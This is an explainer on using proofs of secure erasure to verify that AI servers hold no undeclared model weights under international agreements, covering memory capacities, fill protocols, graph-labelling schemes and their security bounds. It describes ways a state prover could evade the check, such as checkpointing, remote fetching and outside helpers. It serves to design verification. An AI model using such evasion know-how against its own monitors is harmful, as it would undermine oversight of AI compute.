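# Proving by memory wipe that AI servers hold no undeclared model weights

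## What a memory wipe has to prove

In a verified memory wipe, the owner of a computer overwrites its whole memory with data chosen by an outside inspector, then answers timed questions about the contents of random locations. If the answers are correct and arrive fast enough, nearly all of the memory must contain the inspector's data, leaving little room for anything else. Computer security researchers proposed the method in 2010 to show that no malicious software had survived an update on small embedded devices, and named it proof of secure erasure (PoSE). Researchers now propose it for AI servers, to support agreements under which states would let each other's data centres run approved AI models but not train or store secret ones.

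### Prover, verifier and undeclared use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that a state may see a strategic benefit in breaking such an agreement, so its partners will want evidence of compliance. The literature calls the two sides the prover and the verifier. The prover owns and runs the server and has to show what the server's memory holds. The verifier checks this without trusting the prover's hardware or software. Between states, the prover may be a government together with the companies on its territory, and the verifier may be another government or an international body.

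*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the prover confidentially declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and which models, data and code it has used on them. The verifier then has to establish that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large amount of work, and that no large cluster is missing from the declaration. A memory wipe is relevant to the second requirement, which concerns undeclared work on declared clusters. "Large" here means what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, roughly the scale of frontier AI development. Baker and colleagues chose that threshold partly because a finer check would intrude on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware, but they acknowledge that a frontier model might also be dangerous when deployed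 at a smaller scale.

A memory wipe has to prove that a server holds no undeclared weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches rules under which developers would report every model during and after training and would run only models on an approved list, even internally. A prover who keeps unapproved weights on a declared server already has the model and the chips needed to run a model that isn't on the list. A saved training state is just as useful for cheating. Training runs last months, but they can stop and resume from the saved weights and optimizer values (the running averages that steer each update). A prover could therefore spread a secret run over many short stretches, each too small to notice, provided that the saved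 state survives between them.

A wipe breaks that continuity because anything it erases has to be brought back in from outside, where other monitoring can catch it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices on a data centre's cables that record a fingerprint of everything entering and leaving. The record begins when the devices are installed, so a wipe is needed to establish what the machines contained at that point. Some political proposals rely on this kind of monitoring. For example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), would move nearly all American and Chinese AI chips into data centres that both countries audit.

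### Where a server keeps information

*Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post on experiments at Amodo Design, is the most detailed account of such a test on AI hardware. It counts anything that stores information as memory. The smallest and fastest kinds are registers, which hold the numbers in use at that instant, and caches, which keep copies of recently used data. Both are on the processor. Each accelerator (the GPU, which does the AI arithmetic) has high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, next to it, which holds the weights while a model runs. The server's ordinary processors have their own main memory, DRAM. Flash drives, or SSDs, are far slower and keep their contents without power. Network cards and switches also need memory for data in transit and for their own software.

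NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a single rack with 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors spread over 18 server trays.

| Kind of memory | One tray | One rack |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor memory on the GPUs | 160 MB | 2.9 GB |
| HBM | 1,152 GB | 20 TB |
| DRAM | 1 TB | 17 TB |
| SSDs | up to 34 TB | up to 612 TB |

The tray figures for HBM and DRAM come from NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, and the rack totals come from its product page. The SSD figures follow from NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, which lists eight 4 TB drives and a 2 TB boot drive per tray. Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Station Upgraded With GB300 Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip* gives 40 MB of tensor memory per GPU, and the chip's registers and caches add to that. The table leaves out the network hardware, which a wipe of the servers alone does not touch. Each tray has four network adapters and a data processing unit with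 its own Arm processor, and the rack's nine switch trays run their own operating system. NVIDIA's component list gives the number of these parts but not their memory sizes.

The documents give conflicting figures for basic hardware. NVIDIA's component list has four cache drives per tray, the appendix has eight, and Lenovo Press describes a version with up to eight 3.84 TB drives. The appendix also gives 720 GB of HBM per tray, which is inconsistent with 20 TB per rack. Some of these differences reflect different configurations, but a verifier shouldn't guess, so someone has to count the drives. With four 4 TB drives per tray, a rack would have 324 TB of flash. If the verifier asked for a fill of that size on a rack with 612 TB, the fill would leave 288 TB untouched.

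Capacities also change with each generation. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, now entering full production, keeps HBM at 20.7 TB but raises DRAM to 54 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

### How much room a hidden model needs

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters times the bits stored for each. Developers often train at 16 bits or more and then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

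| Parameters | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 7 GB | 14 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 70 GB | 140 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 TB | 2 TB |

A training state is larger than the weights alone. It commonly holds three values for each parameter, the weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. For a trillion parameters, this takes 12 TB, or 6 TB if the developer stores all three values at 16 bits.

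A prover hiding a model will choose its smallest usable form, so the verifier should plan for the sizes in the 4-bit column. A trillion-parameter model then takes up 500 GB, less than half the HBM of a single tray. That is a little over 1% of the rack's combined HBM and DRAM, and less than 0.1% of its total capacity including SSDs. The 12 TB training state would fill more than half of the rack's HBM but only 2% of its SSD capacity.

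The task is harder than these shares suggest, because a prover can split a file across many machines and reassemble it afterwards. A hundred such racks hold 7,200 accelerators, which is within the range that Baker and colleagues call large. If the wipe misses 120 GB in each rack, about one part in 5,000, the gaps add up to 12 TB, enough for the whole training state. Gaps of 5 GB per rack would be enough for the 4-bit weights. To rule out a 7-billion-parameter model, the wipe would have to miss less than 3.5 GB across the whole cluster, though these agreements mainly concern frontier systems, which are far larger.

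### Why the fill must be hard to compress

If the verifier asked the prover to fill the memory with zeros, the prover could store "all zeros" in a few bytes, answer every question correctly and keep the rest of the space for a secret model. Data like this is compressible, meaning a short description can replace a long file.

Random data offers no such saving. There are 2^n different strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions that are more than k bits shorter, so any compression method the prover chooses beforehand will save more than k bits on fewer than one in 2^k strings. The chance of saving more than 100 bits, about 13 bytes, on a random string is below one in 10^30. Cankaya therefore specifies "incompressible noise" as the fill.

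Truly random data has to come from the verifier, however, and sending hundreds of terabytes takes hours. The prover's machine can instead compute the fill on the spot from a seed, a random value of perhaps a few dozen bytes. This fill is pseudorandom, meaning that a fixed rule produces every bit of it, yet no practical test can distinguish it from random data without the seed. But the prover has the seed, and so has a very short description of the entire fill. Security therefore depends on the rule being so slow to compute that the prover cannot recompute a missing block between the question and the deadline.

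Such rules use a hash function, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, for example 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one bit of the input gives an output with no visible relation to the old one. In security proofs, cryptographers replace the hash function with an idealised version called a random oracle, which draws a random answer for each new input and repeats that answer whenever the input recurs. Nobody can therefore work out a new answer from earlier ones. samdorey puts the requirement more simply, saying that knowing one output gives no way to produce another without performing the calculation.

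Treating the hash function as a random oracle lets a verifier measure in hashes how much work cheating takes. A processor that computes 40 million hashes a second computes 40,000 in a millisecond, so a prover with that processor will miss a one-millisecond deadline if rebuilding a missing block takes 60,000 sequential hashes. But no real hash function is a random oracle, and the argument fails if someone finds a shortcut through the real one. The calculation would also be wrong if the prover had a faster processor than the verifier allowed for.

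### Fill, challenge, timeout, reload

The schemes produce the data and measure the delay in different ways, but a complete wipe has the same four steps in all of them.

In the fill, the prover writes the agreed data to every location that the wipe covers. It has to fill them all at once because, as samdorey points out, a prover that wiped one disk at a time could move hidden data between disks. A little memory always stays unwiped, since the program that carries out the wipe has to run in it.

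The verifier then challenges the prover by naming random locations, and the prover returns their contents. If the fill was generated from a seed, the verifier can compute the correct values for those locations beforehand, without keeping a copy of the whole fill. The prover doesn't know which locations the verifier will choose, so it has to keep everything. A prover that has discarded 1% of the fill will lack the stored answer to about one challenge in a hundred.

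The timeout is the longest delay that the verifier accepts, and the verifier must measure it with its own clock. Without a timeout, the prover could recompute the discarded blocks from the seed, or store them on another machine and fetch them when a question arrives. Remote fetching is harder to rule out in a data centre, where fast links connect the servers so that they can read each other's memory. Cankaya says the whole result holds only if remote fetching is ruled out, either by measuring the response time closely enough or by physically disconnecting the machine.

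Finally, the prover reloads the machine with an operating system and the declared data, including the approved weights. If the reload passes over a monitored cable, the verifier has a record of everything that went into the empty memory. The assurance then lasts as long as the monitoring keeps working.

### What lies outside the test

A passed wipe is evidence only about the machines tested, at the time of the test, so it cannot show that no copy of the secret weights exists elsewhere. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on one of the 4 TB drives in the rack described above, and a prover could take that drive out of the building before the inspectors arrive. Baker and colleagues build their framework on accounting for chips because stored data and algorithms take up much less physical space than chips and are harder to track. Stored weights are of little use until someone loads them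 onto accelerators, so the wipe still achieves something, but the verifier needs separate evidence that there are no secret clusters to load them onto. Even the optimistic Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, is expected to locate only 98.5% of existing chips, leaving the remaining 1.5% as a known risk.

A wipe also does not show that the declared model is safe. The reload restores the approved weights byte for byte, along with any dangerous ability that the approval process overlooked. Only an evaluation of the model can reveal such an ability. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. Such use need not involve any undeclared weights.

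### Wiping compared with attestation

An apparently simpler way to learn what a server holds is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key built in during manufacture to sign a statement about the software it is running. Baker and colleagues describe how this could extend to signed certificates for every workload, and they say on-chip methods offer the most transparency of the options they review. A wipe is crude by comparison, because it interrupts the machine's normal work and gives no information about what the machine does afterwards.

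But a verifier can rely on the signature only if it trusts the chip and whoever made it. For its H100 accelerator, NVIDIA wrote new firmware and microcode, adapted its driver and set up the procedure for checking attestations. A Chinese verifier would have to trust an American company for all of that, and an American verifier would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. Honest makers also make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported for 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Flaws in the silicon usually last as long as the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to find than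 accidental flaws. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers hid a malicious function in a chip by altering its chemical doping, without adding gates or changing the layout.

A wipe works without the signature because a full memory has no room for a second set of data. The chip can run any software, provided its answers are correct and on time. The verifier still has to know the machine's true capacity, an upper limit on its computing speed, and whether it can reach other machines. Inspectors can count drives and unplug cables, but a manufacturer working with the prover could build in storage that isn't in the specification, and a wipe sized to the specification would miss it.

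## Filling memory with random data sent by the verifier

In the simplest wipe, the verifier sends as many random bits as the machine can hold, and the machine stores them and sends them back without having to calculate anything. Perito and Tsudik designed this protocol in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) for wireless sensors and similar devices with less than a megabyte of memory. Researchers had recently broken several schemes for remotely checking what software such devices were running. One attack compressed the legitimate code and hid malicious code in the freed space. Perito and Tsudik therefore tried only to ensure that no malicious code was left after the wipe, without trying to detect it.

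The protocol has four messages. The verifier sends n random bits, where n is the size of the device's writable memory, and the device returns them. The verifier then sends the new software, and the device acknowledges it. On the device, one small routine writes incoming data to memory and another reads it out. Both are stored in read-only memory, so malware cannot alter them and they use none of the writable memory.

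The device must not start replying until the last bit has arrived. Otherwise, it could send each bit straight back and store almost nothing.

### The counting bound

Suppose the prover has n bits of memory and keeps k of them for a secret model. After the last bit of the fill arrives and before the reply begins, only n − k bits are free to record the fill, so that part of the memory can be in at most 2^(n−k) states. The reply depends on this state and on nothing else that varies with the fill, so the prover has at most 2^(n−k) possible replies. There are 2^n equally likely fills, and each reply is correct for only one of them, so the prover passes with probability at most 2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k), the same as its chance of guessing k random bits. For example, if it has three bits of memory and hides one, it has at most four possible replies to eight possible fills, so it fails at least half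 the time.

A prover might mix the secret into the fill instead of storing it separately. If the secret is k random bits that the prover must still be able to recover, there are 2^(n+k) combinations of secret and fill, and n bits of memory can distinguish only 2^n of them. At most one combination in 2^k can therefore be recovered in full, which gives the same bound. For real weights, which are not random, k is their size in bits after the best compression the prover can manage.

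A prover that hides just 16 bytes passes with a probability of about 3 in 10^39. This bound holds however fast the prover's processors are, because no calculation can recover random data that the machine never stored. The verifier needs to time the prover only to rule out help from other machines.

*Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note that warns it may contain major errors, describes the same scheme for GPUs. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill 99% of the memory and asks for them back at the end of the period it wants to check, to show that the GPU did little else in between. In a GB300 rack, which has 37 TB of HBM and DRAM, the remaining 1% is still 370 GB, enough for a 700-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

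According to the note, a program can also compute using memory that is already full, if it restores the original contents before the check. This is called catalytic computation, and it means that a full memory does not strictly prove that the machine was idle. The note adds that the trick is probably of little practical use. It also does not weaken the counting bound, because the memory must hold the original fill again when the verifier checks it.

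### Returning a hash

Sending everything back doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik let the device return a short hash of the random data instead. An ordinary hash would be insecure because hash functions read their input in order and keep only a small running state. The device could update the hash as the data came in, discard each piece, and return the right answer without erasing its old contents.

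The solution is a keyed hash, whose output also depends on a key, and the verifier must send the key last. Perito and Tsudik use the final bits of the random stream, at least 128 of them, as the key. The device cannot start the calculation until they arrive. By then the verifier has already sent the rest of the random data, so a device that did not store it cannot compute the hash.

Sending the key after the data is not enough by itself. A common kind of keyed hash hashes the message first and then applies the key to the short result. This works well for authenticating messages, but it would let a cheating device hash the data as it arrived, keep only the 32-byte result and wait for the key. The functions that Perito and Tsudik tested use the key from the start, which prevents this. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, criticise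 Perito and Tsudik's proof as informal because it does not specify what properties the keyed hash must have.

A hash also changes the counting argument, which relied on each reply being correct for only one fill. There are far more fills than 256-bit hash values, so enormous numbers of fills share each value. Treating the keyed hash as a random oracle repairs the argument. Apart from a lucky guess, the prover can then get the right value only by submitting the complete fill and the key to the oracle, so it must have been able to rebuild the fill from memory. Counting now applies to these submissions, and if the prover makes q attempts, the bound becomes roughly q × 2^(−k), plus a negligible chance of guessing the key or the hash value. For a prover hiding even one kilobyte, 2^80 attempts make no practical difference. But the guarantee now depends on the hash function having no shortcut, an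 assumption that returning the whole fill does not require.

### Returning sampled locations

The verifier can also ask for only a random selection of blocks. The reply then contains no information about the other blocks, so the prover no longer has to reproduce the entire fill. A prover that lacks a few blocks passes if the challenges happen to miss them. Its chance of passing depends on how much of the fill it lacks, and the 2^(−k) bound no longer applies to the fill as a whole.

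Perito and Tsudik suggest hashing only a sample of memory to spare the sensor some computation. They divide 640 KB into 5,120 blocks and have the sensor hash 512 of them. If malicious code occupies 1% of the blocks, they put the chance of detection at 99.94%. Their formula, 1 − 0.99^512, gives 99.4%, so the code is about ten times as likely to escape detection as the paper states.

A full proof for sampled blocks came only in 2024, in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* by Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues. In their protocol, the verifier sends a random fill, then asks for one random block in each of a series of timed rounds. The proof is difficult because a cheating prover could store most of the bits of every block, or any other function of the fill that fits, instead of dropping whole blocks. Bursuc and colleagues analyse a single round and extend the result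 to many, without assuming any limit on the prover's computing power. Gil-Pons and colleagues give the example of a device with 8 KB of memory, for which 71 rounds ensure that at least 90% is erased, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheater passes.

### What the protocol assumes

The counting bound covers only the memory the verifier knows about, so n must come from a source the prover does not control.

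Perito and Tsudik (2010) assume that the memory size is fixed and that the attacker can change software but not hardware. They add that software alone cannot verify a device if the attacker can modify its hardware. These assumptions were reasonable because their attacker was malware on a sensor whose owner wanted it removed. In an agreement between states, the attacker is the owner, who can open the case and add a chip. The mathematics carries over to AI servers, but physical inspection has to establish that the memory size is fixed and the hardware has not been modified.

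Even on the sensor, the program was too large for the read-only memory. The basic version took 11,314 bytes and the versions with a keyed hash took between 13,904 and 21,042, but the sensor's processor can lock only 4 KB of its flash memory against overwriting. Perito and Tsudik expected careful optimisation to shrink the code, and they mention other kinds of read-only memory. The program also needed 200 to 274 bytes of working memory that the random data could not fill. Perito and Tsudik propose including those bytes in the hash, since the verifier can predict what they contain on an honest device.

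The remaining assumption is that nobody helps the prover during the test. In the counting argument, a helper's memory would add to n. Perito and Tsudik require complete radio silence and suggest that the verifier enforce it by jamming. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some frequencies. He proves, in a simplified mathematical model of communication, that no protocol can resist a helper that can be arbitrarily close to the verifier, but that a secure protocol exists if the helper must stay beyond some minimum distance. Bursuc and colleagues build on this idea with their timed rounds, which require communication with the helper to be slow rather than absent.

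In a data centre, the equivalent of radio silence is unplugging every cable except the verifier's. That is easier to check than jamming, but inspectors would have to do it for thousands of machines.

### The cost of sending the fill

Transmission already took a large share of the time on the sensor. The radio was rated at 31,250 bytes a second, but Perito and Tsudik measured about 11,000, so sending 644 KB took 59 seconds. Computing the keyed hash took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function.

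Filling 500 TB of the GB300 rack's 649 TB over a 400 Gb/s link, which carries 50 GB a second, would take 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Returning the whole fill would take another 2.8 hours because the two transfers cannot overlap. Memory has grown faster than the links that fill it. The rack holds about a billion times as much data as the sensor, but the link is only 4.5 million times as fast as the sensor's radio.

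A keyed hash of the whole fill is also hard to compute at this size. One processor hashing the rack's contents in sequence at 2 GB a second would need 90 hours. The prover could divide the work among many processors, but the verifier would have to hash the same 649 TB to check the result. Sampling the fill avoids hashing all of it. The verifier can also avoid keeping a copy of the fill by generating the stream from a key that it never reveals. The stream is then pseudorandom, so the guarantee is no longer unconditional, but the prover still cannot recompute any of the stream without the key.

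Parallel links reduce the time in proportion. For a hundred GB300 racks with 18 trays each, the transfer times at 400 Gb/s per link are:

| Memory filled | One link for all 100 racks | One link per rack | One link per tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM and DRAM | 21 hours | 12 minutes | 41 seconds |
| HBM, DRAM and SSDs | 15 days | 3.6 hours | 12 minutes |

The last figure is optimistic because it assumes the drives can write data as fast as the link delivers it. With nine drives in a tray, each would have to write more than 5 GB a second. At a sustained 2 GB a second, a 4 TB drive takes 33 minutes to fill, however many links feed the tray. For a whole pod, a group of up to a few hundred accelerators, Cankaya expects filling the HBM and DRAM to take tens of minutes and filling the SSDs to take hours.

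Sending the same stream to every rack would save the verifier a lot of work, but it is safe only if the racks cannot communicate, because connected racks could share a single copy and use the rest of their memory for something else. The verifier could broadcast the stream to all the isolated racks at once or wipe them one at a time. If it wiped them one at a time, each wiped rack would have to stay cut off from the others until the last one was finished, because otherwise a rack not yet wiped could send it hidden data.

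The verifier could also place its own server on the data centre's internal network, close to the accelerators. With eight 400 Gb/s ports, the server could fill the HBM and DRAM of one rack in about 90 seconds, and of a hundred racks in turn in 2.6 hours. If every accelerator in a rack had its own 400 Gb/s connection and the verifier had enough servers to use them all, filling the rack's HBM and DRAM would take about ten seconds. Filling the SSDs would speed up much less, for the reason above.

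This arrangement has two drawbacks. The network that speeds up the fill also makes remote fetching easier, unless the verifier cables its server directly to the rack under test. The prover also has to allow a foreign computer into the building. Cankaya's threat model includes a verifier that tries to steal weights, so the prover would want to clear its secrets before connecting the server and remove the server before reloading them.

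Perito and Tsudik found that the verifier can save time on the reload by sending the new software, encrypted, as the fill. Without the key, the encrypted software looks random, so the test works as before. Afterwards the verifier reveals the key and the device decrypts the software in place. An AI server could receive its approved weights this way, but the verifier would need its own copy of them, so the method mainly suits models whose weights are public.

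### Computational accounting

One project, which Cankaya described in June 2026 under the name "computational accounting", would apply the streamed fill directly to AI hardware. Cankaya said it would appear soon, but it does not seem to have been published by early December. In Cankaya's short description, an auditor outside the machine streams bytes over the network until they fill all DRAM, HBM and caches, then asks for the contents of random positions under a deadline.

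Cankaya gives no fill times, deadlines or test results for the project. The description does not mention SSDs, which hold 94% of the GB300 rack's capacity. If the design leaves them out, inspectors would have to remove the drives or wipe them separately, but the fill would skip its slowest part, and a single 400 Gb/s link could deliver the remaining 37 TB in about 12 minutes. Caches are also difficult to fill because they normally hold copies of data that is also in main memory. To count as extra capacity, they would have to hold part of the fill that is stored nowhere else, and the machine would have to keep it there while its processors answered the challenges.

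## Filling memory from a short seed

The prover's own processors compute the fill from a 32-byte seed, which avoids the hours of transmission. The verifier can just as easily give each machine a different seed, so connected racks have no common fill to share. samdorey chose a seeded fill for the tests at Amodo Design because it keeps the network link from limiting the speed.

A prover that has the seed can recompute any part of the fill it deletes. The rule for computing the fill must therefore make recomputing take longer than the timeout, while still letting an honest prover fill its memory in a reasonable time.

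### Why simple rules fail

The simplest rule sets each block to H(seed, address), where H is a hash function. The blocks all look random, but a cheating prover can keep only the seed, compute any block on request with one hash, and use the rest of the memory for a hidden model. On a server processor, samdorey measured 40.9 million hashes a second, or 24 nanoseconds per hash.

In a chain, each block is the hash of the block before it, so the prover cannot compute a distant block directly. But a prover that stores every 1,000th block as a checkpoint keeps only 0.1% of the data and can recompute any other block in at most 999 hashes, or about 24 microseconds. If the timeout is one millisecond, the checkpoints can be 40,000 blocks apart, and for a terabyte of 32-byte blocks they take up only 25 MB.

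The verifier could instead make each block the end of its own chain of 41,000 hashes. A cheater would then miss a one-millisecond timeout for every block it had dropped, and storing a value from the middle of a chain would take as much room as storing the block. But filling a terabyte would take 1.3 × 10^15 hashes, about a year on the same processor. Graph-based fills need only a few hundred hashes per block for similar protection, because the blocks share most of the work.

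### Labels on a graph

A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges that never lead back to where they started. The nodes with edges into node n are its parents, p₁ to p_k. Each node has a label, which the prover computes from the labels of its parents:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(p_k))

A node without parents has the label H(n). The seed determines the hash function H, for example by being part of the input to every hash. Computing any other node's label requires the labels of all its parents, and any missing parent label must first be computed in the same way.

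A chain is also a graph, with one parent per node. It is weak because a single stored label cuts it in two, and the prover can restart from the cut. A graph is depth-robust if long unbroken paths remain among the other labels when a cheater keeps any limited number of them.

For example, suppose a memory has room for three labels and the graph has six nodes, each with all the earlier nodes as parents. An honest prover computes labels 1 to 6 in order and stores labels 4, 5 and 6. A cheater stores only two labels and uses the third space for something else. The table shows how many hashes the cheater then needs to answer each challenge.

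| Labels the cheater keeps | Challenge: label 4 | Challenge: label 5 | Challenge: label 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 and 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Whichever of the fifteen possible pairs of labels the cheater keeps, at least one challenge requires it to compute four hashes in sequence. If the timeout allows only three, the cheater fails at least one challenge in three. In a chain of six nodes, by contrast, it could keep only label 3 and compute labels 4, 5 and 6 in one, two and three hashes.

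Bursuc and colleagues give a general definition. Let μ be the number of labels the prover has to store. The graph is (μ, γ)-depth-robust if, after the removal of any s < μ nodes, at least μ − s of the nodes whose labels belong in memory are still at the end of a path of γ or more nodes. The removed nodes represent the labels a cheater keeps. The six-node example has μ = 3 and γ = 4. Earlier definitions required only one long path to survive. That would not be enough for a verifier who asks for one random label per round, because the verifier would almost never pick a single hard label among billions.

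Connecting every node to all the earlier ones is impractical for a real memory. To compute label 6, the prover needs labels 1 to 5 at once, but the memory in the example has only three spaces. With billions of nodes, the hash inputs would also become enormous. Long inputs are a security problem because a device can hash them piece by piece without ever holding the whole input. *Security against space-restricted physical attacks* (Kazana, 2012) therefore applies the hash function to only a few labels at a time. Since each node then has few parents, the edges must be arranged carefully to produce the long paths.

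### Hashes and the timeout

The labels that fill the memory at the end are the robust labels, and samdorey calls the ones the prover computes and discards along the way "scaffolding". The fill is secure if q < γ, where q is the number of hashes a cheater can compute before the timeout and γ is the number it needs to regenerate a missing robust label. samdorey sets the timeout to one millisecond, which makes q about 40,900 on the processor in the test, and chooses γ = 65,536 for main memory.

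The verifier has to base q on the fastest hardware the prover could be using. A processor only 1.6 times as fast as the one in the test would compute 65,536 hashes in the same millisecond.

AI accelerators complicate the estimate because they run thousands of calculations at once. Bursuc and colleagues count every hash the cheater makes towards q, so an accelerator's total could exceed γ, and their theorem would not apply. This may matter less than it seems, because each label on a path depends on the one before it, so a thousand cores cannot follow a single path any faster than one core can. If the proof carries over to parallel hashing, as its reasoning suggests, the condition only has to limit the number of hashes made in sequence, but someone would still have to write out that version of the proof.

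### Pyramids

*One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010; conference paper 2011) uses graph labels to avoid the long transmission in Perito and Tsudik's protocol. The paper is mainly about functions that a virus-infected machine can compute only once, because the computation overwrites the key. Its erasure protocol relies on a related tool, an "uncomputable hash function", which a machine can compute with a certain amount of memory but not with slightly less.

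Kazana builds such a function from a pyramid of hashes. The verifier sends a short random value, for example 128 bits. The prover hashes it with M different positions to get the M labels of the bottom row. Each label in the next row is a hash of two neighbouring labels below it, so every row is one label shorter than the last, until a single label remains at the top. The prover sends back that label, and the verifier compares it with its own result. In this example, the two messages total 256 bits. The prover can overwrite each row with the next, so it needs room for only M + 1 labels.

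To show that a cheater cannot manage with much less memory, Kazana uses a pebble game, in which a pebble on a node represents a label in memory. The player can place a pebble on a node once all its parents have one, and can remove a pebble at any time. Reaching the top takes at least M − 1 pebbles at once, whatever the order of moves. At the start, no path from the bottom row to the top has a pebble on it, and at the end every path does. So at some point the player puts a pebble on the last empty path, and that pebble must go on the bottom row. The other M − 1 nodes in that row have non-overlapping routes to this path, and each route must already have a pebble on it.

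The pyramid gives a stricter guarantee than the condition q < γ. A prover with too little memory can never reach the top label, however long it computes, so the verifier doesn't need a tight timeout to prevent recomputation. But the prover must have no outside contact, or it could forward the verifier's short message to a machine with more memory.

The drawback is that the pyramid requires about M²/2 hashes. For 8 KB of memory and 32-byte labels, this is about 33,000 hashes. Gil-Pons and colleagues found that a microcontroller with built-in hashing hardware computed them in 1.7 seconds, and they recommend this protocol for small memories when the device can be isolated. For 130 GiB, slightly less than the memory of one H200 accelerator, the pyramid would need almost 10^19 hashes. A processor computing 40.9 million hashes a second would take more than 7,000 years.

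### The limit of one thirty-second

*Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) reduced the computation to roughly M times a power of log M while keeping the messages short, but with "slightly more relaxed security guarantees". According to later papers, the protocol provably erases only 1/32 of the memory.

In *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders*, Ren and Devadas explain that the best known way to compute the answer takes the full memory, but that the proof rules out only methods that use less than 1/32 of it. That fraction is a limit of the proof and was not derived from an attack. What a cheater could do with between 1/32 and all of the memory is unknown. For the 1,152 GB of HBM in a GB300 tray, the proof would guarantee the erasure of only 36 GB.

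Ren and Devadas trace gaps like this to the kind of graph these schemes use. It has many separate routes between its inputs and outputs, but the known lower bounds on the memory needed to label it are loose. They write that a protocol with such a gap "can hardly be considered a 'proof of erasure'", and that Karvelas and Kiayias knew the gap had to be very small but could not reduce it.

Karvelas and Kiayias proposed a second protocol, based on hash functions that are hard to invert. Its proof assumes that the cheater cannot compute any hashes while answering the challenges, and Bursuc and colleagues say they know of no way to enforce this. They also point out that in the graph protocol the prover computes labels after receiving the challenge. Even an honest prover therefore responds slowly, so the verifier cannot rule out help from another machine by requiring a fast reply.

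### Allowing for an outside helper

Bursuc and colleagues have the prover compute and store all the labels first, so that answering a challenge takes only a lookup. A lookup is fast enough for the timed rounds they use against an outside helper.

The security definition splits the cheater into a helper and a local device. The helper has unlimited memory and computing power, and it has the seed and all earlier challenges. The local device has M bits of memory to use for the test and can compute at most q hashes per round. Before each round, the helper can load any data into those M bits. The verifier then asks for a random label, and the device has to answer before the helper can react. The cheater wins if the device answers correctly in all r rounds. The definition measures a protocol's security by the highest probability of winning that any such pair can achieve.

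Reloading the device between rounds does not help the cheater, because earlier challenges contain no information about the next one. The helper's best strategy is to load, in every round, the contents that give the device its highest chance of passing a single round. If that chance is p, the chance of passing all r rounds is p^r.

The definition allows the helper to assist with the answers, but it does not cover where hidden data goes during the test. A prover could send secret weights to the helper beforehand, pass the test honestly and then fetch them back. On a sensor, this would count as a new infection after the wipe. In a data centre, the verifier has to prevent it by wiping the machines at the same time and monitoring or cutting the cables between them.

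Bursuc and colleagues presented two protocols in their conference paper and added a third in the extended version. The first is the random fill with timed rounds, described above. The second uses a single large graph to fill memory from a seed, or two copies of the graph if the memory's size requires it. The third, the lightweight protocol, divides the memory into groups of 16 labels and gives each group its own small graph.

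| Protocol | Verifier sends | Hashes per stored label | Hashes to regenerate a missing label (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fill | the whole fill | 0 | cannot be regenerated |
| Large graph | a seed | grows with the square of log m | at least m/2 |
| Lightweight | a seed | about 46 | 16 |

Here m is the number of labels in memory. The lightweight protocol assumes that a cheater can compute fewer than 16 hashes before the timeout. The server processor in samdorey's test computes 16 hashes in just 0.4 microseconds, so AI servers need larger groups.

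Even a small device may have enough time to cheat by computing hashes during a challenge round. Gil-Pons and colleagues filled 8 KB of a microcontroller's memory in 2.1 seconds with the large graph and in 0.6 seconds with the lightweight one. The 71 rounds of challenges over Bluetooth then took about 6.6 seconds, or 93 milliseconds each. At the hash rate implied by the fill times, a cheater who could spend a whole round hashing would compute about 1,700 hashes, but the large graph requires only 256 and the lightweight one only 16. The experiment measured the protocols' speed and did not include a cheater, but it shows that the verifier would have to time answers much more finely than a whole Bluetooth round.

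### The bound

For both graph protocols, Bursuc and colleagues prove that if q < γ, the chance that a cheater passes is at most

(M′ / m)^r + 2^(−w₀)

The memory holds m labels of w bits each, and r is the number of rounds. The cheater uses M bits to answer challenges, which leaves m·w − M bits for hidden data. In the bound, those M bits count as M′ labels, where M′ is M / w₀ rounded up. w₀ depends on which cheaters the bound has to cover.

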